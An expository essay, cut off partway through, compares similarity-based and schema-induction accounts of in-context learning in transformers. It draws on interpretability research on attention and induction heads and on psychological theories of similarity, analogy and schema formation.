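# In-context learning in transformers as similarity-based inference or schema induction

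## What in-context learning is, and the two explanations of it

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a new task from information in its prompt, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay as they were. The usual illustration is a few-shot prompt: several solved examples, or demonstrations, and then an unsolved test item for the model to complete. The one below uses lines from a made-up code that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) devised for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*:

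```
June grape: 1
blue pear: 3
July bird: 0
purple frog: 2
January kiwi:
```

The answer is 1. In this code a month gets 1 with a fruit and 0 with an animal, while a color gets 3 with a fruit and 2 with an animal. The digits are arbitrary, so a model that consistently gets prompts like this right must be using the lines above the test item. It also needs information that the prompt doesn't state, such as that January is a month and that a kiwi can be a fruit. Training stores this information in the weights, which is called in-weights learning.

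In-context learning became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically put 10 to 100 demonstrations of a task into the prompt and let the model continue the text, with no further training. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Across their tasks, the benefit of demonstrations often grew with model size. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from scratch when it reads the prompt or only recognizes a pattern from its training. Recognition seems a more likely explanation for translation into French than for an arbitrary code of months and fruit.

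Demonstrations are also only one way to convey a task. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, apply the term to any use of earlier text that improves later predictions, including following an instruction and even working out what a pronoun refers to. They add that most theoretical and mechanistic research has studied only few-shot prompts.

### How a transformer moves information

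GPT-3 and most language models since are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3), which then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from these probabilities.

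Each layer has two parts, attention and a feedforward block (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). The MLP applies the same calculation separately to the vector at each position, so only attention can move information between positions. Anything the test item gets from the demonstrations must therefore pass through attention at some point, which is why attention is central to both explanations of in-context learning.

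Attention works through units called heads, many to a layer. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three matrices that training has fixed, and gets a query vector $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key vector $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, never later ones, and turns the comparisons into shares:

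$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, and $d$ is their number of components. The softmax makes the shares positive and makes them sum to 1. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ comes from the original transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues included it because dot products of vectors with many components tend to be large, and they suspected that a softmax over very large numbers would be hard to train. Finally, the head computes $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, the sum of the value vectors weighted by the shares, multiplies it by another fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

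The matrices are the same for every prompt, but the shares depend on what the prompt contains, so a frozen network can answer 1 to "January kiwi" after one set of demonstrations and 3 after another. The keys and queries determine where a head takes information from, and the values determine what it takes, so a head can match on one property and copy a different one.

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a particular head or layer causes an answer. An activation is an internal value that the model computes, such as the residual stream at one layer and position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with the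 saved one. If the prediction moves from Rome toward Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test does not detect components that process English or sentences about places in general.

Copying an activation from a working prompt into a spoiled one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two results can disagree. For example, if either of two heads could do a job alone, spoiling one changes little, so a head that normally does the work appears unused. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when another head fails, and cite a case where they made up for about 70% of the loss. A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts that the experimenter chose.

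### One prompt, explained twice

Suppose the model answers the January kiwi prompt by similarity-based inference, weighting each known case by how much it resembles the new one. Each demonstration's score is the number of kinds of word it shares with the test item. "June grape" shares two (month, fruit), "blue pear" and "July bird" one each, and "purple frog" none. A softmax over the scores 2, 1, 1 and 0 gives weights of about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Each demonstration's weight counts toward its own digit, and 1 gets the highest total without any rule about months and fruit. Doubling all the scores would concentrate the weights further, giving "June grape" 78%.

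Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that language models do something of this form:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i e(y_i)\, K(x, x_i)}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

Here $x$ is the test item, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and answer of demonstration $i$, $K$ (the kernel) measures similarity, and $e(y_i)$ is a full vote for the answer $y_i$. The formula uses votes because the digits in the code are only names, and averaging them as numbers would be meaningless. It has nearly the same form as attention, with similarity in place of the exponentiated dot product and the answers in place of the value vectors. Much of its appeal is that the architecture seems built to compute it, though Han and colleagues call the correspondence loose.

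Suppose instead that the model extracts a schema, an abstract pattern of roles and relations that leaves open which things fill the roles. It would work out that each line has a month or color as its first word, an animal or fruit as its second, and a digit that depends on the combination. It would then bind "January" to the first role and "kiwi" to the second, and use the combination to get 1. Once the model has the schema, it no longer needs the example "June grape", and any other month and fruit would have worked as well.

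Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023), in *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, give the best-specified version of this view. They propose that a model learns templates during training, retrieves one that fits the prompt, and ties the new tokens to its slots. They demonstrated this in a different, more transparent kind of sequence model, and only hypothesize that transformers do something similar. In this account the template comes from training and the prompt only selects it, whereas schema induction in the strict sense means forming a schema from the examples that share it. The question in GPT-3's footnote therefore arises again, now as whether the model forms the schema from the prompt or retrieves it from training.

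On the January kiwi prompt, both procedures return 1, so a correct answer is no evidence for either. Other prompts distinguish them better, such as one that Swaminathan and colleagues discuss. It gives two demonstrations of doubling the elements of a list, the first of which turns p, q, r, s into p, p, q, q, r, r, s, s, and then a new list for the model to double. A vote among whole answers must fail here because it can only choose an answer from the demonstrations, and the correct one isn't there. A defender of similarity can reply that the model matches token by token, pairing each step of the new list with the corresponding step in an earlier one. That may well be right, but "corresponding" then means having the same place in a pattern, which is close to what proponents of schema induction mean by a role.

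In the worked example too, though less visibly, much of the abstraction took place before any comparison. The scores counted shared kinds (month, color, animal, fruit). If they had counted shared letters instead, there would have been no good reason for "June grape" to beat "July bird". A schema also needs comparison, to establish that January fits the month role. Pure versions of the two explanations are easy to tell apart in theory, but a similarity mechanism that works on abstract enough features becomes hard to distinguish from a schema.

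### The suggestion that joins them

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) replies to critics who thought that GPT models solve analogy problems only by relying on resemblance to their training data. Most of the reply concerns an experiment with letter strings, but the idea linking in-context learning to analogical reasoning comes from one paragraph on mechanisms near the end. It suggests that in-context learning "may itself depend on analogical reasoning (or more generally, schema induction)". Analogical reasoning here means matching two situations by the relations within each and carrying conclusions from one to the other.

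Their reason is that in-context learning depends on "structured mechanisms for similarity-based inductive inference", and they cite two papers in support. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports n-gram heads, which are related to induction heads but match a longer stretch of preceding text.

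They called it a possibility. The version published in PNAS Nexus under the same title, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), keeps the paragraph almost word for word, including every "may", but has fewer references. It drops n-gram heads, leaving induction heads as the only support cited for the similarity mechanisms, and replaces four works on similarity in human reasoning with a single handbook chapter by Holyoak. The journal ran the piece as a brief report, so the cuts may only reflect a lack of space.

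The paragraph makes four claims, and a person could accept some without the others. The safest is that transformers contain mechanisms that compare the present text with earlier text and use the comparison to predict what comes next. Both cited papers found attention heads that do this in trained models.

The evidence that in-context learning depends on these mechanisms is weaker. Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models and saw in-context learning drop sharply, but for large models they had mainly correlations, and they called their evidence "preliminary and indirect". They also measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 500th and the 50th token of a text, averaged over many texts, whereas Webb and colleagues use the term to mean learning new tasks from a few examples. The two are probably somewhat correlated, since a model that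 uses context better should do better on both, but the mechanism that reduces prediction error later in a text need not be the one that solves a few-shot task. Akyürek and colleagues studied transformers trained on strings from artificial languages, which are even less like large language models.

The paragraph gives no separate evidence for the step from similarity to schema induction. An induction head in its plain form repeats the token that followed the current token last time. One could call that a small schema, since the head works for any pair of tokens, but then training built the schema and the prompt only supplied the tokens. Lampinen and colleagues instead reach analogy by pointing out that a few-shot prompt resembles a problem such as "Paris is to France as London is to what?", because both require finding a relation and applying it to a new item. This resemblance is in the problem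 to be solved, and a system could solve problems of that form without comparing relations, so the mechanism remains open.

The last claim is that all this resembles human thought, "mirroring the central role of similarity in human reasoning". In a loose sense this is hard to deny, but it is a weak claim, because any program that labels a new case by its nearest known neighbor also relies on similarity, and few people would say that such a program reasons as they do. A stronger version would require people and transformers to make the same kinds of comparison over the same kinds of relations. Webb and colleagues did not go that far, and left it to future work to determine whether the mechanisms in language models relate to those in the human brain.

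## Similarity, analogy and schemas in human reasoning

We need an account of how people use examples before we can say whether transformers use them the same way. Psychologists have several, most of them from the 1970s and 1980s. These accounts differ mainly on what people compare when they apply knowledge of an old case to a new one.

### Generalizing by similarity

Someone who gets sick after eating an unfamiliar berry will probably avoid berries that look just like it and worry less about ones that look different. Roger Shepard's 1987 paper, *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that the probability of extending a consequence from one thing to another falls approximately exponentially with the psychological distance between them.

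The distance is psychological, and experimenters estimate it by asking people how similar pairs of stimuli are or by counting how often people confuse them. Multidimensional scaling then arranges the stimuli as points, with similar ones close together. This method assumes that similarity decreases with distance but doesn't assume a particular curve, so the exponential shape is a finding. *Universal Law Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) later reported the same law for stimuli more natural than those in the early laboratory work.

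Shepard also explained the shape, and Shepard and Kannappan restate his explanation in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. The berry belongs to some natural kind, and the whole kind is poisonous. That kind takes up a region of psychological space, which Shepard called a consequential region. The eater knows that the region includes this berry, but not how large the region is or where its edges lie. A nearby berry is more likely to fall inside it than a distant one.

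In one dimension the mathematics is short. Let the region be an interval of length $s$, and let the new berry lie at distance $d$ from the old one. The intervals that cover the old berry can start anywhere along a stretch of length $s$, and those that also cover the new one can start along a stretch of length $s-d$. With intervals of length 4, a berry at distance 1 is inside three quarters of them and a berry at distance 3 is inside one quarter. Since the eater doesn't know $s$, they average over all lengths, using a prior $p(s)$ for how common each length is:

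$$g(d) = \frac{\int_d^\infty (s-d)\,p(s)\,ds}{\int_0^\infty s\,p(s)\,ds}$$

The prior $p(s) = \mu e^{-\mu s}$ assumes the least about the lengths beyond their average, and it gives exactly $g(d) = e^{-\mu d}$. Other reasonable priors give something close to this. So a sensible guesser of any species should produce a roughly exponential decline.

Shepard's law concerns one known case and one new one. For categories that people know from many examples, the standard similarity theory is Robert Nosofsky's exemplar model, from his 1986 paper *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship*. People store the examples they have seen, each with its category, and compare a new item with all of them. In a common version of the model, the probability of putting item $x$ in category A is

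$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} e^{-c\,d(x,x_i)}}{\sum_{\text{all } i} e^{-c\,d(x,x_i)}}, \qquad d(x,x_i) = \sum_k w_k\,|x_k - x_{ik}|$$

Here $x_k$ is the value of $x$ on dimension $k$, $x_{ik}$ is the value of example $i$ on the same dimension, and $c$ sets how steeply similarity falls with distance. The weights $w_k$ sum to 1 and represent how much attention, in the everyday sense, the person pays to each dimension. The formula as a whole has the form of kernel regression and nearly the form of attention in a transformer.

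Nosofsky's stimuli were semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. Suppose a person knows one example of category A, with size 1 and angle 4 on some scale, and one of category B, with size 3 and angle 1. A new figure has size 1 and angle 1, so it matches A in size and B in angle. With $c = 1$ and equal weights, the distances are 1.5 to A and 1.0 to B, the similarities are 0.22 and 0.37, and the probability of answering A is 38%. If the person pays more attention to size, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the distances become 0.6 and 1.6 and the probability rises to 73%. With equal weights, adding a second A example identical to the first would raise the probability from 38% to 55%, because the model sums the similarities within each category.

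The attention weights let one set of memories serve several tasks. Nosofsky had the same people learn different ways of sorting the same figures into categories, and fitted the weights separately for each. This improves the model's fit, but it also means that similarity isn't fixed, even in the leading similarity theory.

Many everyday inferences concern properties rather than category labels, such as inferring that sparrows have hollow bones because robins do. Osherson, Smith and colleagues proposed the similarity-coverage model of such inferences in *Category-Based Induction* (1990). In this model, the strength of an inference is a weighted average of similarity and coverage. Similarity is measured between the conclusion category (sparrows) and the premise category most like it (robins). Coverage is how well the premise categories represent the smallest category that includes both them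 and the conclusion category, which here is birds.

Coverage explains why an extra premise can weaken an argument. People are more convinced that bees have a property when told that flies have it than when told that flies and orangutans have it. Adding orangutans widens the smallest category that includes every animal in the argument from insects to animals, and flies and orangutans together cover that category poorly. Similarity alone doesn't explain the drop, because flies are the closest premise to bees in both arguments.

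The model also predicts that more diverse premises give stronger support, so crows and robins should support a conclusion about sparrows better than crows and ravens do. Osherson and colleagues reported such an effect, but the later evidence reviewed by Giallanza, Rogers and Cohen in *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control, Part 2* is mixed. One large dataset showed no reliable effect for birds or vehicles and a reversed effect for mammals. A more basic limitation is that the modeler has to supply the taxonomy. Robins and helicopters are good examples of things that fly, but "things that fly" isn't a taxonomic category, so the model treats the pair as poor examples of things in general.

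### Too flexible, or too rigid

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that similarity could not explain inference. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) he called it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Any two things share countless properties, so calling them similar is almost uninformative until someone specifies in what respect. Goodman's example was luggage at an airport. A spectator may notice shape and color, the pilot cares about weight, and a passenger cares about ownership and destination. Which bags are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them, and if the chosen respects explain that judgment, calling the bags similar adds little to the explanation.

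Amos Tversky's objection, in *Features of Similarity* (1977), comes from the opposite side. If similarity is closeness in a fixed space, it must be symmetric, since the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. People's judgments are not. They rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, represents things as sets of features:

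$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

The function $f$ measures how salient a set of features is. Shared features raise similarity, and features that only one item has lower it. When $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the distinctive features of the first-named item lower similarity more than those of the second. Tversky's participants knew more features of China than of the other country, so naming China first lowered the similarity rating.

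Changing the alternatives can even reverse a preference. When asked whether Paris, Berlin or York is most like London, most people choose York. If Liverpool replaces Berlin, most choose Paris. In a fixed space, this replacement wouldn't change whether York or Paris is closer to London.

In 2007, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum reported a related problem in word learning. Most adults who see one green pepper labeled "fep" apply the word to peppers of other colors too. Adults who see three green peppers with that label restrict it to green peppers. Each of the three resembles a red pepper about as much as the single one did. A theory that averages similarities therefore predicts no change, and a theory that adds them up predicts that people will be more willing to call the red pepper a fep.

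Xu and Tenenbaum explain the narrowing as Bayesian inference about what the word means. If "fep" meant any pepper, it would be a strange coincidence for three feps in a row to be green. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of peppers are green, and that before seeing any examples people consider "pepper" nine times as likely a meaning as "green pepper". One green example divides those odds by 3, leaving 3 to 1 in favor of "pepper". Three divide the original odds by 27, making it 3 to 1 in favor of "green pepper". This is close to Shepard's approach, in which further examples help locate an unknown region, but here the candidate regions are categories in a hierarchy.

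Giallanza and colleagues reply that these results count only against fixed similarity. On their account, people always generalize by closeness in a continuous space, but the items in front of them change the distances in that space. Ravens are close to robins when the topic is anatomy, but closer to skunks when it is the composition of a painting.

Variants of this idea are old, and Tversky held one. The hard part is explaining how people learn which features matter when nobody tells them. Giallanza and colleagues trained a neural network to do this on 500,000 short episodes, using 293 objects and 385 features from a database of human judgments. Each episode had a hidden feature, such as being found in zoos. The network received two objects with that feature, say a zebra and an elephant, and had to identify the feature and decide whether a lion and a rat shared it. The two objects shared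 many features but only one counted, so the network had to learn how probable each one was. It averaged its representations of the known objects, inferred a context from the average, and used the context to adjust its representation of each new object.

This design produces asymmetry. The question "How similar are crows to robins?" makes crows the context and robins the new item, and the reverse question swaps them. The design also produces narrowing, in which adding a premise weakens an argument. In 2003 Medin and colleagues found that people consider an argument from brown bears to buffalo stronger than one from brown bears and grizzly bears to buffalo. Giallanza and colleagues generated 500 such pairs of arguments, and their network was the only one of five models whose confidence fell when the second premise was added. Confidence rose in the other four: the similarity-coverage model,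 a simple count of overlapping features, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The network did worse on arguments like the one about flies and orangutans, showing no effect where the similarity-coverage model, the feature count and GPT-4 all shifted in the same direction as people's ratings. Across 1,067 arguments from earlier studies, it matched people's ratings about as well as the two older psychological models did. So context inference explains some of the anomalies that a fixed space can't, but not one that a fixed taxonomy handles well.

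The network answers Goodman better than that record suggests, because it explains where the respects for comparison come from. The person has learned which features tend to matter together, and the examples at hand indicate which of them matter now. But a process that works out what a few examples have in common and then judges a new case by that already does much of what other psychologists call abstraction. The remaining difference is in what it can abstract, since the network's features, such as flying or living in a zoo, belong to single objects, and some of the commonalities people notice are not features of single objects.

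### Analogy: comparing relations

Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) introduced what became the dominant psychological theory of analogy. One of its examples is the comparison of an atom to the solar system. Gentner distinguishes attributes, which describe one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the sun attracts the planet, the planet revolves around the sun). To understand the analogy, a person pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, drops attributes such as the sun's color and heat, and tries to carry over the relations.

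Not all relations carry over, however. The sun is hotter than the planets, but nobody concludes that the nucleus is hotter than the electrons. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she calls systematicity. The sun's attraction and greater mass help cause the planets' orbits, so people carry these relations over together. They leave out the difference in temperature because it plays no part in that causal system. If they don't yet know that some part of the system holds for the atom, they can infer it, which is how an analogy produces new conclusions.

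Two things can share attributes, relations, or both. Another star and its planets share both with our solar system, and Gentner calls this literal similarity. A yellow ball shares only attributes with the sun, which she calls mere appearance. In an analogy, the relations match but most of the attributes don't.

Counting relations as additional features misses their bindings, meaning which object fills which role. "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same animals and the same relation, so counting shared elements gives a perfect match. People must track the bindings to tell the two apart. Structure mapping accounts for bindings through a constraint called parallel connectivity, which requires that whenever two relations correspond, the things that fill their roles correspond too.

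Foster and Jones (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Analogical Similarity to Guide Schema Induction and Attention*, illustrate the constraint with a fork in chess, where one piece attacks two others at once. In one position a black knight attacks a rook and a king, and in another a black queen does. Each attack in the first position corresponds to an attack in the second, so the knight must correspond to the queen, the rook to the rook and the king to the king. The knight and the queen fill the same role here even though they move differently. A player who wins material with the knight can therefore look for the matching move with the queen.

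### From two stories to a schema

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak tested whether people use analogies between distant subjects. They used a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumor. Only about 10% of people think of this without help.

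Before the problem, participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all of them mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. He divides his army and sends the groups down different roads so that they arrive at the same time. The fortress corresponds to the tumor, the army to the rays and the small groups to the weak rays. The match is imperfect because the mines would destroy the army itself, whereas strong rays would destroy the tissue around the tumor, and because the medical problem doesn't mention multiple paths to the target.

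Most participants found the solution when given a hint to use the story, but only about 20% to 30% did without one. Forgetting doesn't explain the gap, since people who had memorized the story alongside two unrelated ones could still use it once the experimenters told them to. Most people could evidently map the fortress onto the tumor but, without a hint, failed to notice that the story was relevant. One would expect this if surface resemblance drives what comes to mind, since on the surface a story about a general has little in common with a problem about a doctor.

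If that diagnosis is right, having the principle in a form that mentions neither soldiers nor rays should help. Gick and Holyoak had already suggested one: if a large force would harm the area around a target, split it up and have the parts converge. In their 1983 paper, *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, they tried to get people to extract this principle from the fortress story. They asked some participants to summarize the story, gave others an explicit statement of the principle and showed others a diagram of it, but none of these raised the rate of spontaneous solutions.

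Some participants read the fortress story together with one about firefighters who put out a fire with many small hoses from all sides, and then described in writing how the two were alike. They were reliably more likely to solve the radiation problem without a hint than participants who had read only one relevant story. The principle and the diagram, which had not helped with one story, helped considerably with two.

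The written descriptions suggest why. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) recount that the experimenters sorted them into three levels of schema quality, according to how much of the convergence idea people had listed as a similarity. People who wrote better descriptions were more likely to solve the problem, both before and after a hint. Gick and Holyoak concluded that people had formed a schema by comparing the stories, and that the schema led them to the solution. Someone who reads a single story can't tell which of its details are accidental. Comparing two stories lets them discard the details that differ, such as soldiers and hoses, and keep the shared relations.

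The link between descriptions and solutions is only a correlation, and sharper people may both write better descriptions and solve more problems. But this doesn't explain why the group with two stories did better overall. A second relevant story may still help only because it gives people another chance to remember something useful. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, tested this with people learning negotiation strategies. Comparing two cases worked markedly better than studying the same two separately, which is hard to explain by memory for either case alone.

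A more serious worry, which Catrambone and Holyoak point out, is that participants in the 1983 experiments got the radiation problem immediately after the stories and might well have guessed that the tasks belonged together. In 1986 Spencer and Weisberg found no spontaneous transfer when a delay or a change of setting separated the stories from the problem. The 1983 experiments are therefore good evidence that comparison produces a more usable representation, but weaker evidence that people then apply it unprompted in ordinary life.

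Foster and Jones describe a computational model that plays tic-tac-toe and builds schemas in this way. The model stores past positions, each with a value that reflects how well things turned out. To evaluate a possible move, it compares the resulting position with the stored ones through structural alignment and averages their values, giving the closest relational matches the most weight. When one comparison improves the prediction enough, the model extracts the structure that the two positions share, such as a threat to win in two ways at once, and replaces the particular squares with placeholders. It stores the resulting schema alongside the positions and uses it in later comparisons.

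Foster and Jones require a comparison to improve prediction because a model in their earlier work, which formed schemas from whatever patterns recurred, found many that were frequent but mostly useless. More important for the theory, schemas and remembered positions are stored in the same memory and go through the same weighted average. Foster and Jones hold that the two have no real psychological difference and lie on a continuum from specific to abstract. They built the model to show what the mechanism could do and did not fit it to human data, so it shows that similarity, analogy and schema induction can be parts of one process, but not that human reasoning works this way.

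### Signs that separate the three

Even if the processes work together, they should affect behavior differently. The table applies the theories above to a learner who has seen some solved examples and now faces a new case. Here, similarity means shared surface features only, analogy starts from a single example, and a schema comes from comparing several.

| Change to the task | Similarity | Analogy | Schema |
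|---|---|---|---|
| The new case has the same relations as the examples but looks unlike all of them | Poor performance | Success, if the learner notices the match | Success, with less need for a hint |
| A familiar object appears in a different role | The answer follows the object | The answer follows the role | The answer follows the role |
| The new case moves gradually away from the examples in appearance | Gradual decline | Little change once the learner has found the match, but more trouble finding it | Little change while the case still fits the roles |
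| The learner has one example instead of several | Works if that example is close | Works | No basis for forming the schema |
| The most useful example disappears after learning | The answer may change | The mapping fails, unless another example can replace it | Little change |

The second row is probably the most useful for distinguishing similarity from the other two, because it puts objects and roles in conflict within a single item. It can't separate analogy from a schema, since both follow roles. Separating those requires the last two rows, which are harder to interpret. A person who already knew the convergence principle would solve the radiation problem after one story, or none, and would seem to be very good at analogy. The same is true of a language model that learned the relevant schema in training, so success from a single demonstration is good evidence of analogy only when the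 model is unlikely to have seen the pattern before.

A few-shot prompt also makes the task easier than it was in these experiments, because it puts the demonstrations directly before the test item, in the same format, which strongly hints that they are relevant. Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed to notice, without a hint, that the old case applied, and a language model given such a prompt hardly needs to. A model that does well may therefore be good at mapping the old case onto the new one without being any better than people at noticing, unaided, that it applies.

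## Prediction by matching earlier text: induction heads

The simplest way for a model to use earlier text is to repeat it, and induction heads do this. For example, the opening of Harry Potter mentions "The Dursleys" several times. If a model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", an induction head can predict "leys" after "urs" because "leys" followed "urs" earlier. In similarity-based inference, the known cases would be earlier positions in the text, and the answer for each case would be the token that came next. In the most basic version, only exact matches count.

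### How the circuit works

If a text contains A B and later reaches A again, a head at the second A has to get information from B's position to predict B. Comparing the second A with every earlier token would lead the head to the first A, one position too early, and B resembles A no more than any other token does. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), the circuit needs two layers because B and the second A have no information in common at the start.

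In the first layer, a previous-token head attends by position, regardless of content, so at B it puts nearly all its attention on the token just before, which is A. It copies A's identity into the residual stream at B, which then encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous token was A.

The induction head is in a later layer. Its query vector at the second A encodes A. Its key matrix picks out the preceding token's identity, stored at each earlier position, so the key vector at B also encodes A, and the dot product of the two vectors is large. Its value matrix picks out B's own identity. The head adds this information to the residual stream at the second A, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

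Attention shares must sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when nothing matches. It then typically attends to a token whose value vector has almost no effect, such as the first one in the text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured the attention of all 1,024 heads in the language model Mistral-7B while it processed novels, and found that 60% went to such tokens.

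Induction heads can be built in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a circuit in which the first head finds the earlier A and copies its position, and the second head attends to the token after it. Tracing circuits through the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and must raise that token's probability. This test is strict because patterns learned from English can't help predict random tokens. It is also artificial, but *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that heads which match strongly on random sequences behave similarly on well-formed input.

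### The evidence that induction heads matter

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They studied 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, and measured in-context learning by comparing each model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens.

Their first evidence is that induction heads formed just as this score rose abruptly. In every model with more than one layer, both happened early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and the score went from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average.) One-layer models, which can't contain the circuit, showed neither the abrupt rise nor induction heads. The changes in prediction also fit what induction heads do. The models got better at predicting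 "leys" in a repeated "Dursleys", and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far been followed by "Dursley".

All this evidence is correlational, and for the largest models it rests on about 15 snapshots of training. Olsson and colleagues point out a confound, which is that the models may be learning at this point to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads only one of several results.

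Their second experiment changed the architecture. They let each head blend every key vector with the one before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. The key at B now contains some of A without needing an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models also showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it sooner. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence than a coincidence. It also weakens the confound, since a one-layer model has no other layer to combine with. But Olsson and colleagues present it only for models of one and two layers.

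The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. The score also fell in small models with MLPs, but because MLPs can process the heads' output, the authors consider this only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models. They had no such results for their full-scale models, where the evidence is the correlation in time, a few examples of individual heads, and the similarity between the curves of small and large models.

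*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that silencing all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced their performance on synthetic token sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Silencing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. So induction heads are necessary for at least some learning from the prompt in ordinary language models, though this task was well suited to induction heads.

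Olsson and colleagues found that, after the abrupt change, the score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. But larger versions of GPT-3 often benefited more from demonstrations. We should therefore be cautious about the score, which probably misses much of what makes large models good at few-shot tasks.

### From identical tokens to similar ones

Literal matching fails even on the January kiwi prompt. The last token is a colon, and every demonstration has a colon before its digit, so a head that matches one token would weight all four digits equally. Matching two tokens doesn't help, because "kiwi:" never occurred earlier. To get the answer 1, the head has to match "January kiwi" to "June grape".

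Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models also match text that is similar but not identical. The literal rule completes A B ... A with B. The "fuzzy" rule makes the same prediction from an earlier pair A\* B\* that only resembles A and B in the model's internal representation. They compare this to a nearest-neighbor algorithm. The similarity view of in-context learning depends on fuzzy matching, since few tasks worth demonstrating consist of repeating something word for word.

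Their evidence is a few heads in the 13-billion-weight model that pass the random-token test and also do something more abstract. One follows a sentence through English, French and German, attending to the word that should come next in meaning even where the word order differs. Another handles the code of months, colors, animals and fruit. At the colon after "January bird", it attends mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with it. Across many similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons went to lines of the right category. The head is therefore a little more selective than counting shared kinds, which gave the right line 53% in the worked example with January kiwi.

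The proposed explanation is that these heads apply the same matching operation to facts about a token instead of to its identity. By the time a late head reads the residual stream, earlier layers have added facts such as "this is a fruit" to the vector for "kiwi", so matching on those facts finds similar items. Olsson and colleagues could not trace the circuits of these heads, so this remains a hypothesis. The translation head also scored only 0.20 on their test of copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally, and they guess that later layers finish the translation. A few chosen examples show that fuzzy matching exists, but not how much of in-context learning it accounts for.

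### Longer matches and partial ones

Matching a longer stretch of text is another way to go beyond a single identical token. Akyürek and colleagues studied this with artificial languages. Each language came from a random finite automaton, a machine with 4 to 12 states that emits a symbol whenever it moves between states. A prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the model had to continue them. The test automata did not appear in training, so the model had to learn each language from the prompt.

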